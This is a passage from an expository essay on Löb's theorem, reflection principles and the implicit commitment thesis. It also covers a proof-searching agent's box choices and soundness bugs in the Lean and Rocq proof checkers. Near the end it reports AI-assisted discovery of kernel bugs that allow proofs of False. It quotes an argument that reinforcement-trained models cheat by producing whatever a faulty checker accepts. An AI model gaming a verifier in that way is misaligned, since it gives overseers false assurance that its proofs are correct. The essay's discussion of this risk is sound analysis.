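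Every PA proof uses only finitely many axioms, but longer lists of axioms need stronger induction to justify them. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) gives the standard proof of Mostowski's result as an example of what it calls non-compact reasoning, because no finitely axiomatised part of PA contains the separate arguments for all the finite parts. A single PA proof of "every finite part is consistent" would have to fit into one such part.

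Yudkowsky's sentence is therefore correct if the schema refers to the theory that contains it. The word "becoming" is a bit unfortunate, because it suggests that a working system breaks when it takes its own proofs to be reliable. A sound agent that adopts the schema for the system it has used so far does not break. It now has a stronger system, and the schema does not cover proofs that use the new axioms. (Repeating the step gives a tower of ever stronger theories.)

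### Is it not common sense to trust one's proofs?

In March 2023 a LessWrong user called Thoth Hermes asked why Yudkowsky's post makes this claim. Thoth Hermes thought that Löb's theorem itself supports trust in one's proofs, and that such trust is common sense, since mathematicians believe what they have proved. Thoth Hermes also asked why we should trust Löb's theorem if we can't trust systems like PA, which prove it.

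A reader can accept Löb's theorem without believing in advance that every proof in PA leads to a truth, because the proof above has thirteen lines and the reader can check each of them.

The rest of the objection depended on a misstated formula. Thoth Hermes first stated the theorem correctly, as □(□P→P)→□P, but then used □(□P→P)→□P→P. The extra "→P" makes the theorem appear to justify self-trust, because a proof of □P→P now seems to lead to □P→P itself. The theorem actually concludes that P is *provable*. Thoth Hermes tested the altered formula by substituting a falsehood for P and got "if PA proves that it doesn't prove a falsehood, then it doesn't", which sounds reassuring. The correct formula gives "if PA proves that it doesn't prove a falsehood, then it *does*".

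Thoth Hermes made a second slip by supporting □P→P with the remark that if one can write a proof of P, then P has been proved. That remark is true, but it amounts to □P→□P, an instance of "if X, then X", and doesn't show that P is true whenever it has been proved.

The user hairyfigment replied that PA proves the soundness of all its actual proofs, but not of hypothetical ones. To illustrate the difference, hairyfigment asked whether Thoth Hermes believed that eating babies would be morally required if one could prove that it was. Thoth Hermes said no, because one would have to think it was required before one could prove it.

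This answer assumes more than either of them seems to have noticed. If P is false, □P→P is true only if P has no proof. So someone who says "there could never be such a proof" is asserting ¬□P, which is equivalent to Con(PA) when PA refutes P. A person may have good reasons to believe Con(PA), but PA can't prove it, so PA does not supply the confidence that Thoth Hermes took for a trivial part of using a proof system.

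Being provable in a formal system doesn't by definition make a statement true. Ordinary language probably makes the trivial reading attractive, because people don't usually say that someone has "proved" a thing that later turns out to be false. They say the person *seemed* to have proved it. Knowledge works the same way, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many logics of knowledge include □A→A as an axiom, "if one knows A, then A is true".

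Hairyfigment's distinction holds up, except that PA also vouches for some hypothetical proofs, namely those that use only a fixed finite list of axioms.

### Can one sentence express the trust?

Hairyfigment also claimed that PA's language can express general trust in future proofs only as an infinite series of sentences of the form □P→P. Why not write "for every P, □P→P" instead?

The trouble is that PA's variables stand for numbers. "For every x, if x codes a provable sentence, then …" is fine so far, but one can't finish it with "x", since a number isn't a claim. One has to write "then x codes a *true* sentence", and for that PA would need a formula True(x) such that it proves

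True(code of P) ↔ P

for every sentence P. Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth excludes this. By the diagonal lemma there would be a sentence Q, a formal version of the liar's "this sentence is not true", such that PA proves Q ↔ ¬True(code of Q). Together with True(code of Q) ↔ Q, this gives a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, no formula of its language can do the job.

Tarski's theorem alone doesn't quite establish hairyfigment's claim. It rules out the obvious sentence, but some other sentence A that never mentions truth might still imply every instance of the schema. Löb-style reasoning rules that out too. Suppose that PA + A is consistent and proves "if PA proves P, then P" for every P.

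1. Put ¬A for P. PA + A proves "if PA proves ¬A, then ¬A".
2. PA + A has A as an axiom, so it proves "PA does not prove ¬A".
3. This is equivalent to Con(PA + A), because PA proves ¬A exactly when adding A to PA leads to a contradiction.
4. PA + A proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

That contradicts the supposition. A finite list of sentences doesn't work either, because one can join them with "and" into a single sentence. So hairyfigment was right, as long as we stay within PA's own language.

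This is easy to overstate, though, because no finite list of axioms can replace PA either. The course notes *Second Incompleteness Theorem* derive this from the fact that PA proves "if φ, then φ is consistent" for every sentence φ. A finitely axiomatised theory that included PA would therefore prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. Induction in PA is already an infinite set of axioms, and a machine can recognise instances of □P→P as easily as instances of induction.

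In a richer language, one sentence is enough. Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło (2021), in *The two halves of disjunctive correctness*, describe theories that add a new symbol True to PA, with axioms for how it behaves: "P and Q" is true if both P and Q are, "not P" is true if P isn't, and so on. These axioms cover only sentences of the old language, without the new symbol, so the liar's sentence causes no trouble. The whole of the trust in PA then fits into one sentence, known as global reflection:

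for every sentence P of arithmetic, if PA proves P, then P is true.

The enlarged theory can state global reflection but cannot prove it. With only these axioms for truth, the theory proves no arithmetical sentence that PA did not already prove. If everything PA proves is true, then PA does not prove 0=1, because 0=1 is not true. Global reflection therefore implies Con(PA), which PA does not prove.

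Proving that every theorem of PA is true requires induction for the new truth predicate. The axioms of PA are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, so by induction on the length of the proof, every line is true. The argument gets its strength from this induction along the proof, rather than from the claim that all the axioms are true. *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) shows that adding "all induction axioms of PA are true" to the basic truth theory yields no new arithmetical theorems.

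Cieśliński and colleagues show that a small addition to the basic theory yields global reflection for PA. The added principle is that whenever a disjunction "P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ" of any length is true, at least one of its members is true. This sounds like part of what "or" means, and the basic theory already proves it for each particular length, but not for all lengths at once. The converse principle, that a disjunction with a true member is true, can be added without any new arithmetical consequences.

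Set theory offers another way to get the sentence. D'Anna pointed out in a comment on the *Cartoon Guide* that ZF, a standard axiom system for sets, can define what it means for a sentence to be true of the natural numbers, and proves in a single theorem that everything PA proves is true of them.

The truth theory and ZF are both stronger than PA, and each proves that PA is reliable. Global reflection for PA covers only proofs in PA, not the truth theory's own proofs, which also use the symbol True and induction for formulas containing it. Löb's theorem applies to the truth theory and ZF as it does to PA, so if they are consistent, each proves □P→P about its own proofs only when it already proves P.

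## Whether accepting a system commits an agent to its soundness

If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, yet most people who use PA would be astonished to learn that it was inconsistent. Löb's theorem limits what they can prove in PA but doesn't settle what they ought to believe about it. According to one widespread view, anyone who accepts PA ought also to accept Con(PA) and every sentence of the form □P→P. If that view is right, the modest agent, which trusts each proof it holds but has no general confidence in its proofs, lacks beliefs it ought to have.

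### The implicit commitment thesis

According to Colclough (2024), the philosopher Walter Dean introduced this view as "the implicit commitment thesis" in 2015. The idea is older and owes most to the logician Solomon Feferman. Nicolai and Piazza (2018), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, trace it to work from the 1950s and 1960s and quote a later statement by Feferman. Gödel's theorems show that no single formal system captures mathematical thought, but Feferman thought they also point to a way of using reflection principles to generate, step by step, ever larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory".

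For a theory T, one can spell out the argument like this.

1. The agent accepts T. It takes T's axioms to be true and T's rules to preserve truth.
2. If the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, everything T proves is true.
3. So the agent ought to accept that everything T proves is true.
4. In T's own language, this becomes the schema □P→P, with one sentence for each P.
5. If P is a contradiction, □P→P is equivalent to Con(T). So the agent ought to accept Con(T).

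Line 2 is the induction on proof length, which needs a truth predicate, so T can't carry it out. Line 3 assumes that one ought to accept the obvious consequences of what one accepts. Brauer (2022) defends the thesis in the form of line 4 and treats Con(T) as a special case.

The argument depends largely on what "accepts" means in line 1. If accepting T means believing that its axioms are true of the numbers, the rest follows fairly quickly. But an agent can also accept T in a weaker sense, in which it derives sentences from the axioms using the rules and acts on the results. The agent with the two boxes accepts T only in this weaker sense. It accepts each axiom but has no belief that all the axioms are true, so line 2 lacks the premise it needs.

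### Getting there from weaker assumptions

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive the commitment from two assumptions that look weaker, Invariance and Reflection. Under Invariance, if a very weak arithmetic proves that a fast procedure turns every proof in a theory U into a proof of the same sentence in a theory T, then accepting T commits the agent to everything that accepting U would. Under Reflection, if the weak arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory, then accepting that theory commits the agent to "for every x, φ(x)".

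Now take any sentence P.

1. Form U by adding to T, as new axioms, all the sentences "if n codes a proof of P in T, then P", one for each number n.
2. T already proves each of them, and the weak arithmetic proves that it does. (This is the small reflection principle.)
3. So proofs in U convert easily into proofs in T, and by Invariance, accepting T brings all of U's commitments with it.
4. By Reflection, accepting U commits the agent to "for every y, if y codes a proof of P in T, then P", which is □P→P.

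The same steps with a formula φ(x) instead of P give the uniform reflection schema.

Each assumption is harmless alone. An agent committed only to T's theorems satisfies Invariance, and if T has axiom schemas like PA's, Reflection by itself commits the agent to nothing that T doesn't already prove. Together they allow the step from "T provably proves every instance" to "every instance is true". As noted earlier, Kolmakov showed that a principle of this kind is as strong as uniform reflection, so a sceptic can say that the assumptions already contained the conclusion.

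Invariance is probably the assumption to doubt. A person may accept PA because induction seems obvious. The axioms that turn T into U have never seemed obvious to anyone, and the person accepts each of them only because PA proves it. It is hard to see why calling these theorems axioms should create a new commitment.

### People with a reason to stop

Dean's objection comes from philosophers whose reason for accepting a system is also a reason to accept nothing beyond it. Dean calls a system epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that doesn't oblige anyone to accept statements it can't prove. Nicolai and Piazza describe the two examples.

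William Tait argued that primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which has no quantifiers and builds its functions by a simple kind of recursion, captures exactly the mathematics that needs no completed infinity. A finitist in Tait's sense therefore accepts PRA and nothing stronger. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in 1968 that uniform reflection for elementary arithmetic, an even weaker theory, is equivalent over that theory to the whole induction schema of Peano arithmetic (PA). If accepting a theory meant accepting uniform reflection for it, Tait's finitist would have to accept all of PA. But the finitist has a principled reason to reject PA's induction schema, because it yields functions, such as Ackermann's, that grow too fast to be primitive recursive.

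Daniel Isaacson held that PA's theorems are the truths we can perceive from our grasp of the structure of the natural numbers. On his view, true statements that PA doesn't prove, such as Goodstein's theorem about certain sequences that grow enormously and still reach zero, depend on hidden higher-order or infinitary concepts. Uniform reflection for PA is equivalent, over PA, to a form of induction along an infinite ordering, which PA can't prove, so on his view our grasp of that structure isn't enough to perceive its truth either.

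Nicolai and Piazza add the example of Edward Nelson, who distrusted the assumption that 2ˣ exists for every x. He couldn't accept even the soundness of pure logic, if that means that all numerical instances provable by logic alone are true. For any number m, logic alone proves "if 0 has the property, and each number passes it on to the next, then m has it", by going up from 0 one step at a time. Anyone who accepts that all these instances are true can conclude that this holds for every m, which is full induction. (In a theory as weak as Nelson's the proof is less direct, but the theory still gets all of PA.)

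These cases show that the thesis is not true of everyone who accepts a theory. They are less relevant to someone who accepts PA because its axioms are plainly true of the numbers and who sees nothing suspicious in stronger theories, since that person has no reason to stop at PA. The agent with the boxes has no such view of arithmetic, and it stops at T because it is programmed to.

Nicolai and Piazza weaken the thesis in order to keep it. In their view, anyone who accepts T is committed to a "semantic core": the basic truth theory from the previous section, built on T instead of PA, plus the sentence "all of T's axioms are true". For any T containing elementary arithmetic, the core yields no new theorems in T's language, so the finitist and Isaacson can both accept it. Any further commitments depend on the person's reasons for accepting T. Feferman's reasons bring many, while Isaacson's bring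 none.

The core is easy to accept because it leaves out the step from true axioms to true theorems. It doesn't imply Con(T), as Nicolai and Piazza grant, and it gives the agent no assurance about theorems it has yet to prove. They reply that people may have independent grounds for Con(T). But then confidence in Con(T) rests on those grounds rather than on having accepted T, which leaves rather little of the original thesis.

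Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, examines several arguments for the thesis that accepting a system commits an agent to its soundness, and finds them all inadequate. Some people have concluded from the thesis that a consistency proof can never give anyone a reason to believe that a theory is consistent. Heck suggests treating soundness proofs as explanations of why reflection principles are true rather than as attempts to justify them. Brauer defends the thesis with a new argument from mathematical certainty, and claims that it avoids the difficulties Dean raised.

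### Using arithmetic without believing it consistent

Rejecting the thesis is uncomfortable too. Andersen (2024), in *Logical Akrasia*, starts from akrasia, the Greek word for acting against one's own judgment, which can also describe beliefs. For example, a doctor works out a dosage, then learns that she has taken a drug that causes hard-to-notice reasoning errors. She decides that her belief about the dosage is irrational but keeps it. Andersen defines someone as *logically* akratic if they are committed to a logical principle that their own theory doesn't endorse. An example is an intuitionist who rejects "A or not A" as a general law but uses it to prove results about intuitionistic logic.

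Anyone who uses PA relies on its consistency, since an inconsistent theory can't help them tell truths from falsehoods. But PA doesn't prove Con(PA). The user can either stay agnostic about Con(PA), which Andersen calls "extremely odd at best", or believe it and so be committed to something their theory doesn't prove. Adding Con(PA) as an axiom gives a one-line proof of it, but the user then relies on the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which the new theory doesn't prove either.

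To turn this into a charge of irrationality, Andersen needs a norm about what one may believe. Slightly condensed, the argument runs as follows.

1. The user believes PA and believes Con(PA).
2. The user takes Con(PA) to be a logical principle.
3. The user knows that PA doesn't prove Con(PA).
4. The user believes that it is permissible to believe a logical principle only if PA proves it.
5. So the user believes Con(PA) and also believes that this belief is forbidden.

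Andersen suggests giving up either line 2 or line 4. Line 4 does look hard to defend, because Gödel's theorem implies that no one who relies on PA's consistency can satisfy it. Andersen proposes instead that a person's commitments should match what their whole practice of giving reasons can justify, and that practice includes more than proofs in PA. The user is also better off than the intuitionist, because PA and Con(PA) are consistent together if PA is sound.

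The dilemma is harder for a formal agent whose beliefs are exactly T's theorems, since it has no wider practice to rely on. If T is sound, T proves neither Con(T) nor its negation, so the agent is agnostic about T's consistency. A designer can replace T with T + Con(T), but the agent will then be agnostic about the consistency of the new theory.

### Trusting the rules that produced a thought

Yudkowsky had offered an answer to this kind of regress in an August 2008 post, *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*. According to the summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] You Provably Can’t Trust Yourself*, a later discussion thread, one should trust thoughts because trustworthy rules generated them, not because one thinks them.

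The post compares PA with the two extensions described earlier. Yudkowsky calls PA plus the reflection schema for PA "PA+1", and he calls the inconsistent theory whose schema refers to itself "Self-PA". He illustrates them with pocket calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", an ordinary calculator works out the sum and displays 5. PA+1 is like a calculator that works out what the ordinary one would display, so it also shows 5. Self-PA is like a calculator that works out what it will itself display, so it can display any number, even 54, and be right.

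Yudkowsky's reason for trusting PA is that nobody has ever found it proving a falsehood. This is evidence about PA, and a person could have it without using PA for anything. So the advice supports believing in PA's soundness, but not because accepting PA already commits one to it. A commenter in the later thread takes a similar line: PA can't prove that it proves only truths, but a person can believe this from outside and use it as a premise. (The commenter adds that if the premise were false, PA+1 could prove anything. That is too strong, because PA+1 is consistent as long as PA is 1-consistent, even if PA proves some more complicated falsehood.)

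The advice to trust rules on their merits does not protect an agent from Löb's theorem. Suppose an agent studies the blueprint of a theorem prover, finds the design excellent, and adopts the axioms "if this prover proves P, then P". Unknown to the agent, the blueprint is of its own prover, with the new axioms included. The agent is then inconsistent, even though it trusted the rules on their merits and did not know they were its own. Löb's theorem requires only the derivability conditions, which hold for any program that in fact lists the agent's axioms, whether or not the agent can prove that it does.

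Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have ended the regress, since one can always ask why the framework deserves trust. He concedes that he uses induction to conclude that induction works, but he hadn't been able to show that this is inconsistent and suspected that it may be valid. Humans can perhaps accept this circularity, but an agent that reasons only in a fixed theory T can't follow the advice about T itself. It can follow it only about weaker systems, and it can do so for every one it knows to be sound.

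### A bet on inconsistency

A bookmaker sets up a machine that goes through T's proofs one by one, forever. A ticket costs one nickel and pays a hundred if the machine ever reaches a proof of 0=1. T includes a description of these terms, and T is sound. As usual, the agent looks for a proof that buying is better than declining, or the reverse, and acts on whichever it finds. If it reaches its search limit without finding either, it does nothing.

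Buying is better if T is inconsistent. Otherwise Con(T) is true and declining is better. An agent with T alone finds no proof that either choice is better, so it does nothing and keeps its nickel. An agent with T + Con(T) has a very short proof that declining is better, so it also keeps its nickel.

The two agents act differently when the bookmaker asks them to sell a ticket. The seller receives a nickel and must pay a hundred if the machine finds a contradiction. The agent with Con(T) proves that selling is better and takes the nickel, while the agent without Con(T) reaches its limit without proving this and gets nothing. The second agent would lose a nickel if the bookmaker treated silence as an order for a ticket.

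The bookmaker then sets up a second machine, which searches for contradictions in T + Con(T). The agent that sold the first ticket can't prove that selling the second is better. If the designer adds the consistency of T + Con(T) as another axiom, the agent earns one more nickel but has the same problem with the third machine.

If the first bet has a deadline, so that the machine stops after N proofs, an agent using T alone can then settle it by checking the same N proofs and finding no contradiction. But that calculation may well exceed the agent's search limit. An agent with Con(T) needs only a few lines, whatever N is.

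A supporter of the implicit commitment thesis could argue that the agent without Con(T) is incoherent. The agent opens whichever box a proof recommends, even though an inconsistent T would also contain a proof recommending the lethal box. It already stakes its survival on T's consistency, so it seems strange for it to refuse a nickel on the same condition.

This is a good argument for the designer, who chose T and the acting rule, presumably believing that T is sound. The designer should therefore sell the ticket. But the argument doesn't give the agent a proof of Con(T). The agent misses a profit, but it isn't incoherent in the bookmaker's sense, because no combination of these offers guarantees it a loss as long as not responding counts as declining.

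The agent that has Con(T) as an axiom has its own weakness, because doubts about T's consistency don't change its price. *How Might PA be Inconsistent?* (2011) recounts that Edward Nelson announced a proof that year that PA is inconsistent, then withdrew it after a major flaw was found. A human seller might well have raised the price of tickets on PA while experts were checking the proof. An agent with Con(PA) as an axiom would have kept selling them for a nickel, since its one-line proof of Con(PA) would not have changed.

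### What a trusting observer can prove

In the bet, the designer knows that selling is safe and the agent doesn't, though the only mathematical difference between them may be that the designer assumes T is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use this difference, with strictly defined terms, to build a theorem about AI systems in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 conference FORC.

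- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain, by answering "don't know".
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- It is a *human-level reasoning system* if it can solve every instance of a task for which a human has a provably correct solution. A system that uses randomness only has to succeed with some probability above zero.

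The theorem is that no system has all three properties. The main case is program verification, in which the system judges whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. For such a system A, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes another program P and a record of a run of A as input.

1. G checks whether the record shows a genuine run of A on P that ended with the verdict "well-behaved".
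2. If so, G runs P on this same input and returns something different from P's result.
3. If not, G stops at once.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because G runs P only after A has certified that P halts. But an accurate A can't certify G. If it did, someone could run G on its own code and the record of that certification. G would then have to run itself on the same input and return something different from its own result, so it would never finish and A's verdict would be false. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate therefore has a short proof that G always halts, even though A can't certify it.

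Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for deciding whether one point of a graph can be reached from another. They also prove a version with a time limit. For any limit on the number of steps, some program doesn't halt within it, and people who trust the system can prove this briefly, but the system must abstain unless it runs for almost the whole limit.

The human solution counts as "provably correct" only because the definition of trust supplies its main premise. A could use the same short argument to prove "if A is accurate, then G is well-behaved", but it lacks the premise that A is accurate, just as T lacks Con(T). If the trust is misplaced, the people who rely on it haven't proved anything about G. The proof assumes only that A is a program whose runs one can check, so if a person's reasoning worked like such a program, there would be a G for that person too.

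Panigrahy and Sharan separate their result from the argument of John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who concluded from Gödel's theorem that human minds can do what no machine can. A common objection to that argument is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. The newer theorem concerns specially built instances rather than general human superiority, and a system that fails on them may still solve a vast number of others. Engineers could also extend A so that it certifies G, although the extended system would have its own new G.

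The result also arises without the demand that A never make a mistake. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that always finishes and gives probabilities, each within 0.25 of the true chance that a program halts. For any such system, some program halts with probability at least 0.99, yet the system always abstains on it.

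## What theorems are worth if the system is inconsistent or unsound

The designer may have chosen a T that proves a contradiction, or one that is consistent but still proves false sentences. In either case, the agent with the two boxes would go on acting on T's theorems, because its program doesn't check whether T is consistent or sound. How much harm this does depends on which fault T has and on what the theorem is about.

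### A contradiction somewhere in the search

If T is inconsistent, it proves that each box is better than the other. Box B is lethal, so the agent's survival depends on which proof it finds first.

Searching for proofs in order of length usually protects the agent if T is inconsistent. Suppose the shortest proof of a contradiction in T has a million lines, while the proof that A is better follows directly from the description of the boxes and has perhaps twenty. A proof by explosion that B is better would contain the million lines plus a few more. The agent would open A long before reaching it, and with a search limit of half a million lines it could never find the contradiction.

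The inconsistency matters for harder questions, because T can prove any sentence in roughly a million lines by first deriving the contradiction. If comparing next week's boxes without using the contradiction takes two million lines, the agent will first find two proofs by explosion, one in favour of each box. These have the same length, since they differ only in which box their last lines recommend, so the agent's choice depends on its rule for breaking ties. If the program goes through proofs of equal length in alphabetical order, the agent will always open A, whatever the boxes contain.

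### Waiting for a bell

A consistent theory can't yield recommendations for both boxes, but it can leave an agent waiting forever. Let T now consist of PA + ¬Con(PA), the consistent but unsound theory from earlier, and a description of the agent's situation.

A machine like the bookmaker's stands next to the boxes and searches PA's proofs for a proof of 0=1. If it finds one, it rings a bell and pays out a hundred nickels. The agent can open A now and get one nickel, or leave the boxes shut and wait. T proves that the bell will ring, and therefore that waiting is better, so the agent waits, but the bell never rings.

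No observation will show the agent that it is wrong. After a million silent steps, T proves that the machine did not ring in its first million steps, which is compatible with its ringing later. For each number n, T proves that the bell does not ring at step n, but it also proves that the bell rings at some step. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. A finite proof can use only finitely many of the theorems about particular steps, so no proof derives a contradiction from them.

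A deadline changes this, as it did with the bookmaker's ticket. If the machine pays only for a ring within N steps, T can prove that it won't pay, and an agent with a large enough search limit then opens A.

### What consistency alone secures

"The bell never rings" and "this program never opens box B" both have the form "for every y, C(y)", where a machine can check C(y) for each particular number y. Logicians call these Π1 sentences. If T contains PA and is consistent, every Π1 sentence that T proves is true.

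1. Suppose T proves "for every y, C(y)", but the sentence is false.
2. Then some particular number n fails the check.
3. T can carry out the check on n, so T proves ¬C(n).
4. T also proves C(n), which follows from the theorem in line 1.
5. So T is inconsistent.

The argument doesn't require T's axioms to be true. If PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that a program never opens box B, then the program never opens it, even if the proof uses a false axiom.

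If T is consistent, its theorems about the output of a program that halts are also true. If a program halts with output 7, T can prove step by step that the output is 7. T also proves that a run has only one output, so it would be inconsistent if it proved that the output was 8. Comparing two boxes with known contents is a computation of this kind, so a consistent T with the right description of the boxes will never lead the agent to choose box B.

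"The bell will ring" has the form "for some y, C(y)", and logicians call such sentences Σ1. T proves every true Σ1 sentence, because it can check the number that makes the sentence true, but a consistent T may prove false ones as well. If T proves no false Σ1 sentences, it is called 1-consistent. 1-consistency also guarantees that a theorem like "every request eventually gets an answer" is true, because T can derive a Σ1 theorem from it for each particular request, and all of those are true. But a 1-consistent theory can still prove false sentences of a more complicated form, such as "from some day on, the bell stays silent forever".

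T can formalize the five-line argument about its own proofs, so it proves "if Con(T), then □P→P" for every Π1 sentence P. An agent whose theory is T + Con(T) can therefore believe every Π1 theorem of T before T proves it. It doesn't get the same assurance about the theorems of its own theory.

Even if T is inconsistent, its theorems can be useful to an agent with limited time. Suppose again that the shortest contradiction has a million lines, and that the agent has a thousand-line proof of "for every y, C(y)". Then C(n) holds for every n that T can check in, say, 900,000 lines. If C(n) were false, the check would prove its negation, and adding the thousand-line proof would give a contradiction of about 901,000 lines. The theorem may still be false, but any exception would take more than 900,000 lines to check.

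### Turing's bridge

Alan Turing and Ludwig Wittgenstein argued about inconsistent systems in 1939, when Turing attended Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics. *Wittgenstein on Contradiction and Consistency* (2013) quotes earlier remarks in which Wittgenstein called mathematicians' fear of contradiction superstitious. His example in the lectures was the liar paradox. If a man says "I am lying", it follows that he isn't, and then that he is. Wittgenstein responded, "Well, so what?" He argued that nobody has any use for the sentence, and that anyone who worries about it can decide to draw no conclusions from it.

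Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, finds two objections in Turing's replies. The first is that deciding not to draw conclusions from a contradiction wouldn't help, because one could still derive an arbitrary statement by some other route. The second is about engineering. Turing imagined clerks who use a system of calculation to build a bridge, which falls down before somebody finds a contradiction in the system. In the transcript in *The Bridge (Lecture XXII)* (2020), Turing held that nobody can be confident in applying a calculus without knowing "that there is no hidden contradiction in it". One of his examples was Frege's logic, in which Russell's paradox produces a contradiction. Turing said that someone who multiplied in Frege's system could use the paradox to get a wrong result.

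Wittgenstein replied that bridges collapse either because engineers have a law of nature wrong or because they have multiplied wrongly. Neither mistake seemed to him to have much to do with contradictions. The philosopher Charles Chihara later added a third reason, that the engineers may correctly follow rules that are themselves unsound. They could then recheck their data and their physics and find no mistake.

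Matthíasson defends Wittgenstein against Chihara. Suppose one line of a very long calculation gives 12 × 12 = 144, another gives 12 × 12 ≠ 144, and the engineers unknowingly derive a false figure from the pair. Wittgenstein's engineers have a rule against drawing conclusions from contradictions. They have broken it, so they *have* miscalculated, and a thorough recheck would find the error. *Not a difference of opinion* (2024) goes further and reads Wittgenstein as never denying that bridges would fall, but asking what Turing's claim meant.

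For a system with explosion, Chihara is right. An agent that opens box B because of a contradiction in T has applied every rule correctly, and its description of the boxes is accurate. Wittgenstein seems to have agreed about such systems, since he said in a later lecture that if people accept that anything follows from a contradiction, they no longer have a calculus. Turing's example of multiplication is also a good one, because a multiplication is a computation that halts, so a consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic never proves a wrong product. If the clerks reach a wrong product without making a mistake, their system must be inconsistent.

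Nobody can apply Wittgenstein's rule by looking at one step at a time. The last step in the proof of explosion takes "P or Q" and "not P" and concludes Q. Clerks make that kind of step every day, and the clerk who makes it here may not know that "P or Q" came from a colleague's proof of P. Matthíasson assumes that the engineers have already adopted a logic in which the fatal step counts as a mistake, and such a logic has to forbid some steps that look harmless.

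### Proofs of False in working software

Users of proof assistants are in much the same position as Turing's clerks. The theory they actually use is whatever the kernel accepts, so a programming error in the kernel can make it inconsistent even if the logic on paper is sound. A user who exploits such an error can prove "False", these systems' absurd sentence, and from it anything else.

The developers of Rocq, formerly called Coq, publish a list of serious errors. The version 8.20 copy of this list, *critical-bugs.md*, has about fifty fixed bugs and six unfixed ones. The entries give the affected versions, the finder and, where known, an exploit and the risk of triggering the bug by accident. One bug confused constructors in data types with more than 256 of them. Another mistranslated names, so the system treated True and False as the same. Many of the bugs, but not all, require a specially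 crafted file or plugin. Enrico Tassi found one by running a separate checker over a large mathematical library, and according to the list it "could be exploited by mistake".

After fixing a bug, the developers often keep the exploit as a test. Lean has a similar collection. One test, `nat-rec-rules`, is an invalid proof of False that every Lean proof checker must reject. It catches checkers that compare the rules in a file with themselves instead of deriving the correct rules independently.

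On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) announced that Patrick Hulin had found an error in Lean's kernel with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1.) Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later. The same day, Lean (2026) warned that a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem.

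*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, traces the bug to how the kernel processed certain nested data types. The kernel built an auxiliary type that omitted some arguments, so it never checked them. The logic itself was not at fault. Kumar's file also got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. Nanoda checked the arguments that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which the file exploited with an expression placed in those arguments. De Moura concluded that a second checker is still worth having, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date.

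In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. One of them involved a counter that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. Red Hat (2026) recorded in August that Rocq's termination checker could accept a definition that never terminates, which gave a value equal to its own successor and therefore a proof of False. In another Rocq bug that Red Hat recorded, a consistency check that a user had switched off inside one module stayed off after the module ended, although the system reported that it was on again.

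The developers treated all of these as bugs in programs, which is reasonable for users who keep their proofs, because they can run an old proof through the repaired kernel to see whether it still passes. An agent that stores its proofs can do the same. If it remembers only that it once proved something, it has to search for a proof again.

If the kernel is faulty, it also matters where a proof comes from, contrary to the earlier advice. According to Lean's notes on the three September bugs, the bugs matter for proofs from an untrusted source, because all of them need deliberately constructed input. An agent that goes through proofs in order of length may take longer than the age of the universe to reach such an input, but a program that has learned to produce whatever the kernel accepts could reach one much sooner. Max, one of the bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*,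 expects this kind of trouble. He argues that AI companies are under commercial pressure to train models on theorem proving, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. But he says it is unclear whether any of the bugs OpenAI reported were found this way.

### Logics that contain the damage

A designer could change the logic so that a contradiction does less harm, instead of looking for the contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) calls a logic paraconsistent if a contradiction in it does not imply every sentence. One reason to want such a logic is that people already reason with inconsistent theories. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons circle the nucleus without losing energy, although Maxwell's equations, which were part of the same theory, require them to radiate. Physicists did not infer every possible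 claim about electrons from this contradiction. Hewitt (2013), in *"Hidden" contradictions*, quotes Wittgenstein's prediction that people would one day be "proud of having emancipated themselves from consistency" and points out that there are now whole conferences on such systems.

Relevance logics, which Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed, require a real connection between premises and conclusion. They give up disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q, which is the last step in the proof of explosion. Graham Priest's LP, the "logic of paradox", shows how this step can fail. In LP a sentence can be true, false or both, and an inference is valid if the conclusion is true or both whenever every premise is. If P is both and Q is only false, then "P or Q" and "not P" are each both true and false, but Q is only false, so the inference is invalid.

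LP blocks some inferences that are useful to an agent. From "the nickel is in A or B" and "it isn't in B", the agent can't conclude that the nickel is in A, even if nothing about the boxes is contradictory. LP also loses modus ponens when "if P, then Q" is short for "not P, or Q", as it is in classical logic, because modus ponens is then the same form of inference.

Adaptive logics, pioneered by the logician Diderik Batens, are meant to recover the lost inferences. They allow disjunctive syllogism until a contradiction turns up, then withdraw the conclusions that depended on the contradictory sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example using letters, which works just as well with boxes. The agent starts from five premises.

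1. The porter came by.
2. Either the porter didn't come by, or the porter had the keys.
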